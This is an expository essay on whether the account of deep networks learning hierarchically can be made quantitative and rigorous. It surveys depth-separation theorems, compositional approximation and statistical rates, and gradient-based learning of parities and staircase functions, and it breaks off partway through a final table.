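# Hierarchical Learning in Deep Networks: Can the Account Be Made Quantitative and Rigorous?

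## What it means to say that deep networks learn hierarchically

Deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, underlies today's image recognition, speech recognition and language models. According to a long-standing explanation of its success, such a network first learns to detect simple things in its input and then combines them, layer by layer, into complicated ones. A network that labels photographs, for example, would learn to find edges, combine edges into wheels, and combine wheels with other parts into a car. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, call this a common heuristic explanation and count its formal proof among the central goals of deep learning theory. It is hard to say what would make the account true, how much it explains, or which observation would count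 against it.

### Networks, training and the cost of learning

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. Each layer consists of units, which take a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and apply a fixed non-linear function to it, most often max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Layer ℓ computes h_ℓ = σ(W_ℓ h_(ℓ−1)), where h_0 is the input, W_ℓ is the table of weights and σ is the non-linear function. Depth is the number of layers. Without σ, the whole network would compute only weighted sums of the input, which a single layer could do. A feature is any quantity the network computes from the input on the way to its output, such as whether an edge is present at a certain place, though researchers have no agreed formal definition.

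Deep networks usually learn their weights from labelled examples, by a procedure that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe in a review for the journal *Nature*. The network processes some examples, and an objective function measures how far its outputs are from the correct labels. The gradient of that function gives, for each weight, how much the error would rise if the weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, L for the error and η for the step size. Stochastic gradient descent does the same with a small batch of examples at a time. The error depends only on the final output, and the procedure does not specify that any layer should detect edges or wheels. If an edge detector appears in the first layer, it is because it helped to reduce the error at the output.

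The target is the function from inputs to correct labels, and a learner's sample complexity is the number of examples it needs to reach a given accuracy. Suppose the inputs have 100 coordinates and the target is a polynomial of degree four. There are about 4.4 million different products of four coordinates, and a learner with no further information must estimate a coefficient for each. If the target is the square of a quadratic expression, however, 5,050 coefficients determine it, and a learner that found the quadratic expression first could learn the target from far fewer examples. Much of the theory concerns whether training can find that expression when the examples show only its square.

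Kernel methods are the standard comparison because they learn no features. The designer chooses the features φ_1(x), φ_2(x) and so on in advance, and the method learns only the weights in the sum w_1φ_1(x) + w_2φ_2(x) + …. The features may be numerous and strongly non-linear (the 4.4 million products could be used, for example), but they stay the same whatever the labels are.

A neural network can behave this way too. If its layers are very wide and its initial weights have a certain common scale, tiny changes in many weights add up to a large change in the output, while the hidden features stay close to their random starting values. Theorists call this the lazy regime, and the corresponding kernel the neural tangent kernel. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an experiment that Chizat and colleagues first ran in 2019,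 in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When the output is multiplied by 0.1, the hidden weights grow and cluster around the directions of the smaller network's three units. When it is multiplied by 30, they barely move but the error still falls, so a falling error alone is not evidence that a network has learned features.

### From the cat's cortex to the textbook

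The picture of simple detectors feeding complex ones came from physiology. Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. What they called simple cells responded to a bar or edge of light at one orientation and one position. Complex cells also responded best to one orientation, but they kept responding when the bar or edge shifted position. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a simple cell receives signals from cells in the relay station between eye and cortex whose small round receptive fields lie along a line. A complex cell, in turn, would receive signals from several simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions. They had no direct evidence for these connections and called their diagrams "obviously tentative". They also remarked that a complex cell is in one respect *less* selective than the cells thought to feed it, since its response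 depends little on where the edge lies.

Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, built the scheme into a working network and added higher stages. The network alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells. S-cells respond to particular local patterns, and training changes their incoming connections. Each C-cell has fixed incoming connections from a group of neighbouring S-cells tuned to the same pattern, and responds when at least one of them responds strongly. Each further stage covers a larger part of the image and responds to more complicated patterns. Training used no labels; for every image, the procedure picked out the most active S-cells and strengthened the connections that had driven them. In computer simulations, each pattern came to excite just one cell of the last layer, wherever in the image it appeared. Fukushima already conceded that the hierarchy of Hubel and Wiesel "does not hold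 in its original form", because some complex cells receive signals straight from the relay station, but kept it as a description of the main flow of information.

By 2015 the idea was being used to explain why deep networks worked in practice. LeCun and colleagues trace the convolutional network, then the main architecture for images, back to the neocognitron, which lacked a way to train all the layers together from labels. They write that the first layer typically detects edges, the second detects motifs (particular arrangements of edges), the third may assemble motifs into parts of objects, and later layers detect whole objects. They also claim that "many natural signals are compositional hierarchies", and give speech as another example, in which sounds form phonemes, phonemes form syllables, and syllables form words. They claim a benefit from depth only when the data has a suitable structure.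 Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's 2016 textbook describes a similar hierarchy, from pixels through edges, corners and contours, and object parts to a car, a person or an animal. Lecture courses such as Hacettepe University's *Introduction to Deep Learning* reproduce it.

### Four claims in one story

The story of edges, wheels and cars runs together four claims, any of which could be false while others are true.

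- The data claim: the target is itself hierarchical. The label "car" depends on the pixels through intermediate quantities, such as the presence of a wheel, and each step from one level to the next is simple.
- The representation claim: the trained network computes complex features from simple ones, so that whatever detects wheels takes its input from whatever detects edges.
- The order claim: during training, simple features emerge before complex ones.
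- The cost claim: this is why depth helps. A learner that builds up the target in steps needs fewer examples, or less computation, than one that fits it directly.

Some of these claims can hold when others fail. A network trained in the lazy regime on perfectly hierarchical data learns no features of any complexity, even though the data claim holds. Deep linear networks have many layers but no non-linear function between them. Simon and colleagues recount a 2014 analysis of these networks by Saxe and colleagues, in which training from suitable initial weights acquires the components of the task one after another, starting with those that link input and output most strongly. Despite this orderly progression, the network can only ever compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so it doesn't build complex features from simple ones. The claim that depth reduces the number of examples needed could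 fail even if the other three held. A network might learn edge detectors and then wheel detectors from hierarchical data, and a shallow network might still do equally well with the same number of examples.

The claims also call for different evidence. Images of what excites individual units bear on the representation claim, but not on the resources that learning requires. The data claim is more about photographs and sentences than about networks, and so far it rests largely on plausibility. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) argues that people can supply extensive and fine-grained labels for the data that networks learn from, which suggests that the targets are hierarchical. This argument gives the claim some support, since people do recognise wheels and windows as well as cars. But it does not show that "car" is a simple function of the things people can name, or that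 a network would pass through the same steps.

### Two working definitions

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, define hierarchical learning as representing a complicated target as a sequence of simpler functions, and thereby reducing the number of examples and the running time needed to learn it. Their conference version (2023) places this definition beside two older sentences, one by Bengio from 2009 and one from the 2016 textbook. Both describe complicated features or concepts built out of simpler ones, but neither mentions a reduction in examples or running time. Including that reduction makes the definition much more demanding, because someone now has to show that other kinds of learners need more examples and time.

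Two details of their definition matter for the theorems. First, "efficient" has its usual computer science meaning: the number of examples and the running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the input dimension d, even when the permitted error shrinks like one over a power of d. Second, the network must *learn* the combinations. The neural tangent kernel of a deep network also has a layered formula, but the random initial weights determine how each layer combines the one below, so Allen-Zhu and Li do not count it as hierarchical learning.

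Ren and colleagues call a function, or a process that generates data, hierarchical if it is a composition of simpler functions or processes. They call a learning process hierarchical if it exploits that composition efficiently. These definitions separate claims about the data from claims about training, so a target can be hierarchical even if the learner makes no use of the hierarchy.

The first half of that definition is very permissive, as Ren and colleagues partly acknowledge by offering it only as a heuristic. For example, a tree of two-bit parities can compute the parity of 100 random bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so this parity is a composition of very simple functions. Yet the label is statistically independent of any 99 of the bits, so a learner that looks for the lower steps of the tree finds no correlation between them and the labels. Ren and colleagues' general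 recipe therefore requires the output to correlate with its lower-level parts, and they note that without this correlation a hierarchical target can be difficult even for deep networks. Most of the definition's substance is in its second half, which concerns what it takes to exploit the structure.

Neither definition specifies how the network must be trained. Allen-Zhu and Li distinguish hierarchical learning from training one layer at a time, because in their setting the lower layers learn good features only when the higher layers train with them. Ren and colleagues, however, prove their main theorem for a network trained one layer at a time. Both cases fit a broader definition, in which hierarchical learning means learning a complicated target by first learning simpler parts of it and then building on them, more efficiently than learning it directly.

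### What "quantitative" and "rigorous" ask for

A quantitative account predicts numbers, most simply how many training examples a network needs. In the Random Hierarchy Model, which generates artificial data, a label expands through L levels of rules into a string of symbols. At each level, every symbol is replaced by s new ones in one of m ways. The model's inventors conjectured that the number of examples needed scales as m^L for a deep network and as m^(s^L) for a shallow one. With m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, that is 512 against roughly 17 million, ignoring constant factors. Training both networks and comparing how many examples each needs would test the conjecture.

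An account of hierarchical learning should also derive scaling exponents from the structure of the data. If the error falls as n^(−β) with the number of examples n, halving it takes four times as many examples when β is one half and sixteen times as many when β is one quarter. Simon and colleagues report that no existing framework derives such exponents robustly in realistic settings. A theory can also make the order of learning quantitative by predicting how many examples are needed before each feature appears. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) describes such a predictive theory as still missing in general, and supplies one for two-layer networks on a particular family of targets.

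"Rigorous" can mean proved from stated assumptions. Ren and colleagues have proved half of the conjecture above, that a deep network can learn from about m^L examples. The other half, that shallow networks need vastly more, remains unproved. Their proof assumes that the network's wiring matches the tree of rules, and it applies to real images only to the extent that they have a similar structure. A correct proof can also fail to give a useful number. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* gives bounds that are polynomial in the size of the problem but, as the paper acknowledges, probably far from the best possible, so an experiment that needed far fewer examples would not contradict them.

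The other meaning is a test that the account could fail. Simon and colleagues prefer this one, giving accurate predictions of the typical case priority over guarantees that cover the worst case. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) moves in this direction by replacing gradient descent with a simpler layer-by-layer calculation and stating as an explicit hypothesis that the calculation can stand in for the real process. By this standard, finding edge detectors in one layer and wheel detectors in a later one is weak evidence, because if the wheel detectors had turned up elsewhere, or not at all, a defender could have said that the network had used other parts. It would be much harder to explain away the failure of a prediction that the wheel feature will not form below a stated number of examples, and that a shallow learner will still fail at that number.

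## What depth lets a network represent

A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, provided the layer is wide enough. More depth may let a network represent some of these functions with fewer resources, but it does not make new functions possible. The simplest resource to study is the number of units. An approximation separation is a proof that a deep network of modest size can represent a function that no shallower network of modest size can. Such proofs involve no training or examples, so they bear only indirectly on whether depth makes functions easier to learn. They are relevant because a network cannot learn a function it is too small to represent.

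### Folding a line

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gave an example that needs only one input. The tent map T takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns 2x if x is at most one half, and 2(1 − x) otherwise, so its graph is a triangle of height 1. Two units with the non-linear function max(0, z), known as ReLUs, are enough to compute it:

T(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 1/2).

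The output again lies between 0 and 1, so a network can stack such modules, each taking the previous one's output as its input.

Suppose the network applies the tent map T twice. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, and T(T(x)) traces a complete triangle. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) falls back to 0, and T(T(x)) traces a second triangle. Each further application doubles the number of triangles, so after k applications the graph is a sawtooth with 2^k straight pieces. The network uses k hidden layers of two units each to produce it.

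A network with one hidden layer of w units outputs a weighted sum of w functions, each of which bends at one point of the line, so its output has at most w + 1 straight pieces. For k = 10 the sawtooth has 1,024 pieces, so a network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units to represent it, while the deep network needs 20. In general, the sum of two functions with a and b pieces has at most a + b pieces, whereas their composition can have ab. The output of a network with l layers of m ReLUs therefore has at most (2m)^l pieces, a bound that grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

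A learner usually doesn't need to match a function exactly, so Telgarsky also bounds the error of networks that are too small. Suppose n evenly spaced points are labelled alternately 0 and 1, as the sawtooth labels them. A function with t straight pieces crosses the level 1/2 at most 2t − 1 times, and Telgarsky derives from this that it mislabels at least a fraction (n − 4t)/(3n) of the points. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 101 pieces, so when n is 1,024 it mislabels at least 20 per cent of the points, while the deep network mislabels none.

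*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the argument to inputs of any dimension. It proved that for every k, some network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes a function that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units can approximate with an average error below 1/64.

However, the sawtooth is a strange target because its slope is 2^k, which exceeds a thousand at k = 10. The deep network reaches this slope with no weight above 4 because slopes multiply from layer to layer. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures a function's complexity by the size of the weights it requires instead of the number of units. By that measure, the sawtooth is exponentially complex at every depth, so the advantage of depth disappears. The construction is also sensitive to the height of the tents. If each tent reaches only half its height, every output falls in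 the left half of the interval, where the next tent map only rescales it, so ten layers compute a single triangle.

### From two layers to three

Telgarsky's theorems compare many layers with far fewer. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, showed that one more layer can matter. From here on, depth means the number of hidden layers plus one for the output layer, which only takes a weighted sum, so a depth-2 network has one hidden layer. For each sufficiently large input dimension d, Eldan and Shamir construct a target and an input distribution. A depth-3 network whose width grows as d^(19/4) computes the target, but every depth-2 network with fewer than about e^(cd) units has a mean squared error above some fixed level, however large its weights. Here c is a fixed positive constant.

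The target depends almost entirely on the length of the input vector. Two hidden layers can easily approximate such a function. The first approximates the square of each coordinate, the squares are added to give the squared length, and the second applies the required function to that sum.

A network with a single hidden layer builds its function by adding units that each vary in only one direction. Each unit's Fourier transform lies along a line through the origin, which widens into a tube once we account for the distribution of inputs. A function that depends only on the input's length has frequencies spread evenly over all directions. In high dimensions, each tube covers an exponentially small share of a large sphere, so if such a function has substantial high-frequency content, covering it takes exponentially many tubes, and therefore exponentially many units.

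Less contrived targets can also be hard for depth-2 networks. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2016) considers the function that equals 1 inside a ball and 0 outside. Sums and differences of such functions approximate Eldan and Shamir's target. If depth-2 networks of modest size could approximate every ball function very accurately, adding them together would give a depth-2 network of modest size for the hard target, which Eldan and Shamir ruled out.

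For the next ten years nobody proved an exponential gap between two larger fixed depths, such as 3 and 4. The tube argument requires the output to be a sum of functions that each depend on one direction, which is no longer true with a second hidden layer. Counting pieces also fails, because a network of fixed depth and polynomial width (at most some fixed power of d) has only polynomially many pieces along any line. A shallower network can produce as many with a polynomial increase in width.

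The known hard functions were also too simple to show a separation at larger depths, which needed a different kind of target function. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, proved that when a function depends only on the length of the input vector or on a single coordinate, increasing the depth from 3 to any larger fixed number brings at most a polynomial saving in network size, under mild conditions on the inputs.

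### An exponential gap at every depth

In August 2026 such a target appeared. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proved that for every k ≥ 2 and d ≥ 2 there is a function with values between 0 and 1 that a depth-(k+1) network of width at most Cd⁴ computes exactly, where C is a fixed constant. Any depth-k network of width at most

2^d / (2d(k − 1))

has a mean squared error of at least 1/24 on a suitable distribution of inputs, again with no limit on its weights. For d = 100 and k = 3 the threshold is about 3 × 10²⁷ units per layer, while d⁴ is 10⁸. For d = 20 the threshold is only about 13,000 and d⁴ is 160,000, so the gap opens only in fairly high dimensions.

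The construction resembles the sawtooth, in which each tent map makes two copies of the function that follows it. Safran's copying map makes 2^d copies with one hidden layer. It places a tiny cube near each corner of a d-dimensional hypercube and stretches each one to full size, so that the following function appears once in every cube. The starting function is a single tent in one coordinate. Its best approximation by an affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant) is the constant one half, with a squared error of 1/12. Applying the copying map k − 1 times gives the target.

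Safran shifts each cube slightly off its corner and makes it small enough that no hyperplane meets more than d of the cubes. If they sat exactly at the corners, one hyperplane could pass through half of them, since half of the corners lie on a common face.

Now take a network that is one layer too shallow, with w units in its first hidden layer. Each of these ReLUs bends only along one hyperplane, so together they bend inside at most wd of the 2^d cubes. In every other cube each first-layer unit is either constantly zero or an affine function of the input. The whole first layer is then affine there, and the second layer can absorb it. On those cubes the network is effectively one layer shallower, and it faces an exact copy of the previous target, for which it is again one layer too shallow. Repeating the argument k − 1 times leaves a purely affine function facing a single tent. The total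 error is at least

(1/12) · (1 − wd/2^d)^(k−1),

which is at least 1/24 as long as w stays within the stated width.

The construction requires either an exponentially steep target or inputs exponentially far from the origin. To keep hyperplanes from meeting too many cubes, the cubes must have a side of about 2^(−Cd³), for some constant C, which makes the target exponentially steep. Safran stretches the input space until the slope is at most 1, but this moves all of the inputs to an exponential distance from the origin.

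A second theorem in the paper, comparing depths 4 and 3, avoids the problem. Its target is defined on an ordinary cube and has a slope of at most 2√d, and a depth-3 network needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units in its first layer to match it everywhere. The theorem covers only exact agreement, so a much smaller depth-3 network might still approximate the target closely.

### Why a better-behaved version is hard to prove

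Vardi and Shamir had already explained why the exponential scale might be difficult to avoid. Their argument connects neural networks with threshold circuits, which take zeros and ones as input and whose units output 1 if their weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Complexity theorists have long tried to show that some function has a polynomial-size threshold circuit of some constant depth but no polynomial-size threshold circuit of depth 3. As of Safran's paper, they had not succeeded.

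Suppose a ReLU network of polynomial width and fixed depth k′ approximates some target, and no such network of depth k does, where k is at least 4. Suppose also that nearly all inputs lie within a polynomial distance of the origin, that their distribution is not squeezed into extremely thin regions, and that the target's values are moderate. Vardi and Shamir then rebuild the deeper network:

1. Round every input coordinate to a fine grid and write it in binary.
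2. Carry out the network's additions and multiplications on the binary digits. Threshold units can do this in a fixed number of layers.
3. Convert the binary result back to an ordinary number.

All but the first and last layers of the rebuilt network form a threshold circuit of depth 3k′ + 1. If some polynomial-size threshold circuit of depth k − 2 computed the same function, replacing those layers with it would give a depth-k network for the target, and by assumption no such network exists. So the separation for neural networks implies one for threshold circuits.

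Separating depth 5 from some larger fixed depth in this well-behaved setting would thus solve the open problem about threshold circuits of depth 3. From depth 6 onwards, a further obstacle applies. In 1997 Razborov and Rudich showed that a broad family of proof techniques, including most of those in use, cannot establish such lower bounds against circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions. No efficient procedure can distinguish these functions from random ones, and most experts believe they exist. Threshold circuits of depth 4 can compute plausible candidates for pseudorandom functions.

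Safran's hierarchy avoids this barrier because its inputs lie at exponential distance, where Vardi and Shamir's theorem does not apply. The barrier also means that the lack of theorems about more ordinary inputs is not evidence that depth is useless there, since a proof that depth is useful could be out of reach even if it is. The exception is depth 4 against depth 3, where a well-behaved separation would have no known consequences of this kind. Safran suggests this separation as the natural next step.

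### Targets made of small parts

The separations so far rest on functions designed to be hard. Poggio and several collaborators start instead from a structure that they think natural tasks have. The main example in Poggio, Anselmi and Rosasco (2015), *I-theory on depth vs width*, is a binary tree. A function of eight variables combines them in pairs, then combines the four results in pairs, then combines the last two. Each of the seven component functions has only two inputs. This is a precise version of the data claim, and the paper argues that it holds for vision because images contain several overlapping objects made of parts.

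*Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016) compares such functions with arbitrary functions of d variables. Let m be the smoothness, roughly the number of bounded derivatives. Approximating an arbitrary function to within an error ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/m) units, and this exponential growth in d is the curse of dimensionality. For a binary tree, a deep network needs on the order of (d − 1)ε^(−2/m) units, because it can approximate each two-input component separately. With eight variables, smoothness 2 and an error of 0.01, that is about 700 units instead of 100 million, ignoring constants. *Function approximation by deep networks* (Mhaskar and Poggio, 2019) covers any arrangement of components without loops, and attributes the advantage of deep networks to their ability to copy the target's arrangement.

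Part of this advantage comes from information about the target, not from depth itself. Poggio and colleagues acknowledge that their deep network has the target's structure built into its wiring, while the shallow one has no such information built in. The shallow network's figure is also for arbitrary smooth functions, and a particular function with a tree structure may be much easier to represent. For example, a tree of two-bit parities computes the parity of d bits, but Eldan and Shamir note that a single hidden layer of about d units also computes it, because the answer depends only on how many of the bits are 1.

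### The hardest component sets the rate

Approximation theory counts units, and the cost claim is mainly about examples. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, makes the connection. The learner sees n inputs with noisy values of a target f = g_q ∘ … ∘ g_1 ∘ g_0, applied from right to left. The components at level i have smoothness β_i and depend on at most t_i variables each. Apart from logarithmic factors, a suitable network then reaches a mean squared error of

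max over i of n^(−2β*_i / (2β*_i + t_i)).

The effective smoothness of level i, β*_i, is its own smoothness multiplied by the smoothness of every later level whose smoothness is below 1. Because the rate is a maximum over levels, the hardest level determines the rate for the whole function. The number of input variables d does not appear in the exponent.

Some numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the target has 100 inputs and all functions have smoothness 2.

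| Most inputs to any component | Error falls as | Examples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no structure) | n^(−1/26) | about 67 million times as many |
| 10 | n^(−2/7) | about 11 times as many |
| 2 | n^(−2/3) | about 2.8 times as many |

A single component with ten inputs moves a target from the last row to the middle row, even if all the other components have two.

Schmidt-Hieber also proves that, in the main cases, no method can beat this rate for all functions in the class, again up to logarithmic factors, so networks are close to optimal. The network does not need to match the target's number of levels or its wiring, which answers part of the objection about built-in information. Its depth should grow like the logarithm of n, and only a limited number of its weights may be nonzero.

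The paper contrasts networks with wavelet estimators, which fit a weighted sum of features fixed in advance and so resemble kernel methods. The test case is a function of the sum of the inputs, h(x_1 + … + x_d). If h has smoothness 1 and d is 100, a wavelet estimator needs at least 2^51 times as many examples to halve its error, while a network needs 2.8 times as many. The comparison supports learned features over fixed ones, but it doesn't show a benefit of depth. One hidden layer can represent this target easily, since every unit can compute its output from the same sum of the inputs.

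### Does every computable function qualify?

*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), which lists the language model GPT-5 as co-author, argues that at any fixed numerical precision, every function a computer can evaluate efficiently is built from small parts. The proof uses the standard fact that a computation with polynomially many steps unrolls into a circuit of polynomially many logic gates, each with at most three inputs. A few ReLUs can compute each gate, so a deep network of polynomial size can carry out the whole computation.

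The result is correct as a statement about existence, but too general to explain why deep learning works. Pseudorandom functions also have the structure, because they are efficiently computable, but by definition no efficient learner can predict them better than chance. The structure therefore cannot explain why some functions are learnable and others are not.

The connection with statistical rates is also weaker than it looks. Schmidt-Hieber's constants depend on the number of levels and on the components' smoothness. But the circuit may have more levels as the precision increases, and its components are gates that jump between 0 and 1. Poggio can replace the gates with smooth versions, but errors may then multiply from one level to the next. The paper's bound on the accumulated error grows exponentially with the number of levels when each level can magnify differences.

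Poggio includes a theorem about learning for simple models that predict the next symbol in a sequence. It requires training sequences that show the result of every gate, so the model can learn each gate separately. A photograph labeled "car" contains no record of the intermediate steps, and the hierarchical account is supposed to explain how a network finds them without that record.

### From a small network to a trained one

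None of these theorems shows that natural data needs deep networks. Telgarsky concedes that the sawtooths form a family that is "in no sense dense" among functions, and Safran's inputs lie in tiny clusters that are exponentially far away. On more ordinary inputs, a shallow network can be enough. Safran cites a 2021 theorem by Hsu and colleagues for inputs spread uniformly over a cube. If the slope of the target stays below a fixed limit, a depth-2 network of polynomial width can approximate the target to any fixed accuracy. Photographs resemble neither uniform noise nor distant clusters, so neither theorem settles whether they need depth. Schmidt-Hieber calls it "conceivable" that many practical problems have the compositional structure in his theorem.

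The separations also do not show that training would find the small deep network. Schmidt-Hieber's rate holds if the training error is close to the lowest value that any allowed network could reach. If the gap is larger than the rate, the gap determines the prediction error. The paper leaves open whether gradient descent gets close enough.

The sawtooth shows how training could fail. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, let the target be ten tent maps applied in sequence, and suppose that the first layer computes the first tent correctly. Its output y has zero correlation with the target, because the remaining nine tents give the same result for y and 1 − y. The same is true of each of the first nine tents' outputs. A learner that judged its features by their correlation with the labels would therefore have no basis for keeping any of the nine, even though the small deep network needs them all.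 Algorithmic separations, which also require training to find the deep solution, have to use targets whose simpler parts are detectable from the labels.

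## How labels reveal the simpler parts of a target

Gradient descent learns about the target only through the target's correlations with the derivatives of the network's output. Let N(x) be the network's output and f(x) the target, and let the error be the average of (N(x) − f(x))²/2. The gradient for a weight θ is then the average of (N(x) − f(x)) · ∂N(x)/∂θ, which depends on the target only through the average of f(x) · ∂N(x)/∂θ. If that average is close to zero for every weight, the weights move almost as they would for any other labels for which these averages are close to zero.

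### Parities

The clearest examples have d independent inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Every function of these inputs is a weighted sum of products of inputs, and its Fourier spectrum is the set of products with nonzero weight. Different products are uncorrelated, so each product's weight equals its correlation with the function. A parity is a single product, such as x_1x_2x_3x_4, so no smaller product correlates with it.

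With d inputs there are 2^d possible parities. For any function g(x), the squared correlations with all of them add up to the average of g². This holds when g is the derivative ∂N/∂θ, whatever the network. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion parities, so the derivative's squared correlation with a randomly chosen one is on average less than a billionth of the average of g². *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves that the gradient is essentially the same whichever parity produced the labels, and that making the network deeper or wider does not help. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) recounts experiments in which a network did no better than guessing once the input reached 30 bits.

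An older result concerns learners that never see individual examples and instead make statistical queries. In each query, the learner asks for the average of some function of input and label, and receives an answer correct to within a tolerance τ. *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (2024) restates a 1994 theorem by Blum and colleagues that learning parities of m bits takes on the order of 2^m τ² queries. For 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.01, this is about 10²⁶ queries.

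Neither result proves that stochastic gradient descent must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct a parity from the gradients on individual random inputs. Solving a system of linear equations recovers a noiseless parity from little more than d examples, but the information needed to do this is lost when a learner sees only approximate averages.

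### Climbing a staircase

The sum x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4 is much easier to learn than the single product x_1x_2x_3x_4, even though both have degree four and depend on the same four inputs, and the sum contains the product as its last term. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, explain why by looking at the first gradients. In a hidden unit that computes σ(w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d), the initial weights are about 1/√d. If the target is the single product, the gradient for w_1 is roughly proportional to w_2w_3w_4, which is about d^(−3/2), or a thousandth when d is 100. The same holds for the other three weights, so none can grow quickly until the others have.

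With the sum as target, each term prepares the next:

1. The term x_1 pushes w_1 directly, with a strength that does not shrink as d grows.
2. The term x_1x_2 pushes w_2 in proportion to w_1. This push was weak at the start, but becomes strong once w_1 has grown.
3. The term x_1x_2x_3 pushes w_3 in proportion to w_1w_2, which is now large as well.
4. The term x_1x_2x_3x_4 does the same for w_4.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, tried this with 30 inputs and a sum of ten such terms. A five-layer ReLU network learned the sum almost perfectly, learning the shorter products first. The same network with the same settings made no progress on the product of ten inputs alone, although it had learned that product as the last term of the sum.

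They also proved that a suitable network can learn any target that meets two conditions. The first is the staircase property, which holds if every product of two or more inputs in the target's spectrum contains an input whose removal leaves another product in the spectrum. The second is that the nonzero weights lie between 1/M and M in size. If the spectrum contains s products, the network learns the target to within an error ε, using an amount of time and a number of examples that are polynomial in d, s, M and 1/ε.

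In this unusual network, each unit squares a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, and the output is the sum of all units. Each unit receives sparse random connections from the layer below and from the raw inputs. The same random rule sets all the connections in a layer, so the designer cannot hide another learning algorithm in the wiring. Training uses layerwise coordinate descent, which visits the units one at a time from the lowest layer upwards. At each unit, it adds a little noise to the weights, trains only those weights, sets the smallest to zero and freezes the result.

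Because the connections are so sparse, a unit has at most two inputs that are not constantly zero. If these are u and v, each +1 or −1, the unit can compute their product, since uv = (u + v)²/2 − 1. Suppose the target is x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3. A unit connected to x_2 and the constant 1 stays at zero, because x_2 alone does not correlate with the target. A unit connected to x_1 and the constant learns x_1, which leaves an error of x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3. A later unit that receives the learned x_1 and x_2 then learns x_1x_2, and one above it learns x_1x_2x_3.

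This is hierarchical learning in the full sense, with a proved bound on the resources it needs. The squaring, noise and pruning are there mainly to make the proof work. The paper conjectures that ordinary ReLU networks learn the same targets, but fail on targets whose lower steps are missing. An example is a staircase that begins at products of d/2 inputs and continues up to the product of all d. A statistical query learner can start from the full product, which is always present, and remove inputs one at a time, but a network that builds up from small products has none to start from.

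### Merged staircases and leaps

The 2021 condition is stricter than necessary. The sum x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_1x_2x_3x_4 has no product of three inputs, but its single-input terms already reveal which four coordinates matter. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) requires only that the products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. The sum x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4 meets this condition, but x_1 + x_1x_2x_3 does not, because its second term adds both x_2 and x_3.

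Their networks have a single, very wide hidden layer, and training uses each example once. The target depends on a fixed number P of the d inputs, and it must have the merged-staircase property to be learned from a number of examples proportional to d. The target x_1 + x_1x_2x_3, for instance, lacks this property. The weights w_2 and w_3, on x_2 and x_3, each grow at a rate proportional to the other, and for large d both start so close to zero that neither grows enough before the examples run out.

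The property is also sufficient for almost all choices of coefficients. The exceptions come from symmetry. For example, the target x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_4 does not change if we swap x_1 with x_2 and x_3 with x_4, so w_1 and w_2 grow alike, as do w_3 and w_4. The network then cannot distinguish the target's x_1x_3 term from x_2x_3, which is not in the target. The main sufficiency proof uses an unusual non-linear function, (1 + z)^L with L = 2^(8P), whose degree is about four billion when P is 4. The paper extends the result to more ordinary functions under a further technical condition.

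In their 2023 paper, Abbe and colleagues measure how far a target is from being a merged staircase. Its leap is the smallest k for which some ordering of the products brings in at most k new inputs at a time. Merged staircases have leap 1, x_1 + x_1x_2x_3 has leap 2, and x_1x_2x_3x_4 has leap 4. The paper conjectures that, apart from exceptional coefficients and logarithmic factors, one-pass stochastic gradient descent needs about

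d^max(Leap − 1, 1)

steps. Each step costs about d operations in a network of fixed size, so training time grows as d^max(Leap, 2).

The exponent is consistent with the gradient sizes above. A product of k undiscovered inputs contributes a gradient of about d^(−(k−1)/2) to the weight on each of those inputs. Distinguishing a signal of size c from sampling noise takes about 1/c² examples, so detecting this gradient takes about d^(k−1) examples.

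For targets of degree six, the numbers of examples compare as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Target | Leap | Kernel method | One-pass gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1⋯x_6 | 6 | at least d⁶ | d⁵ |
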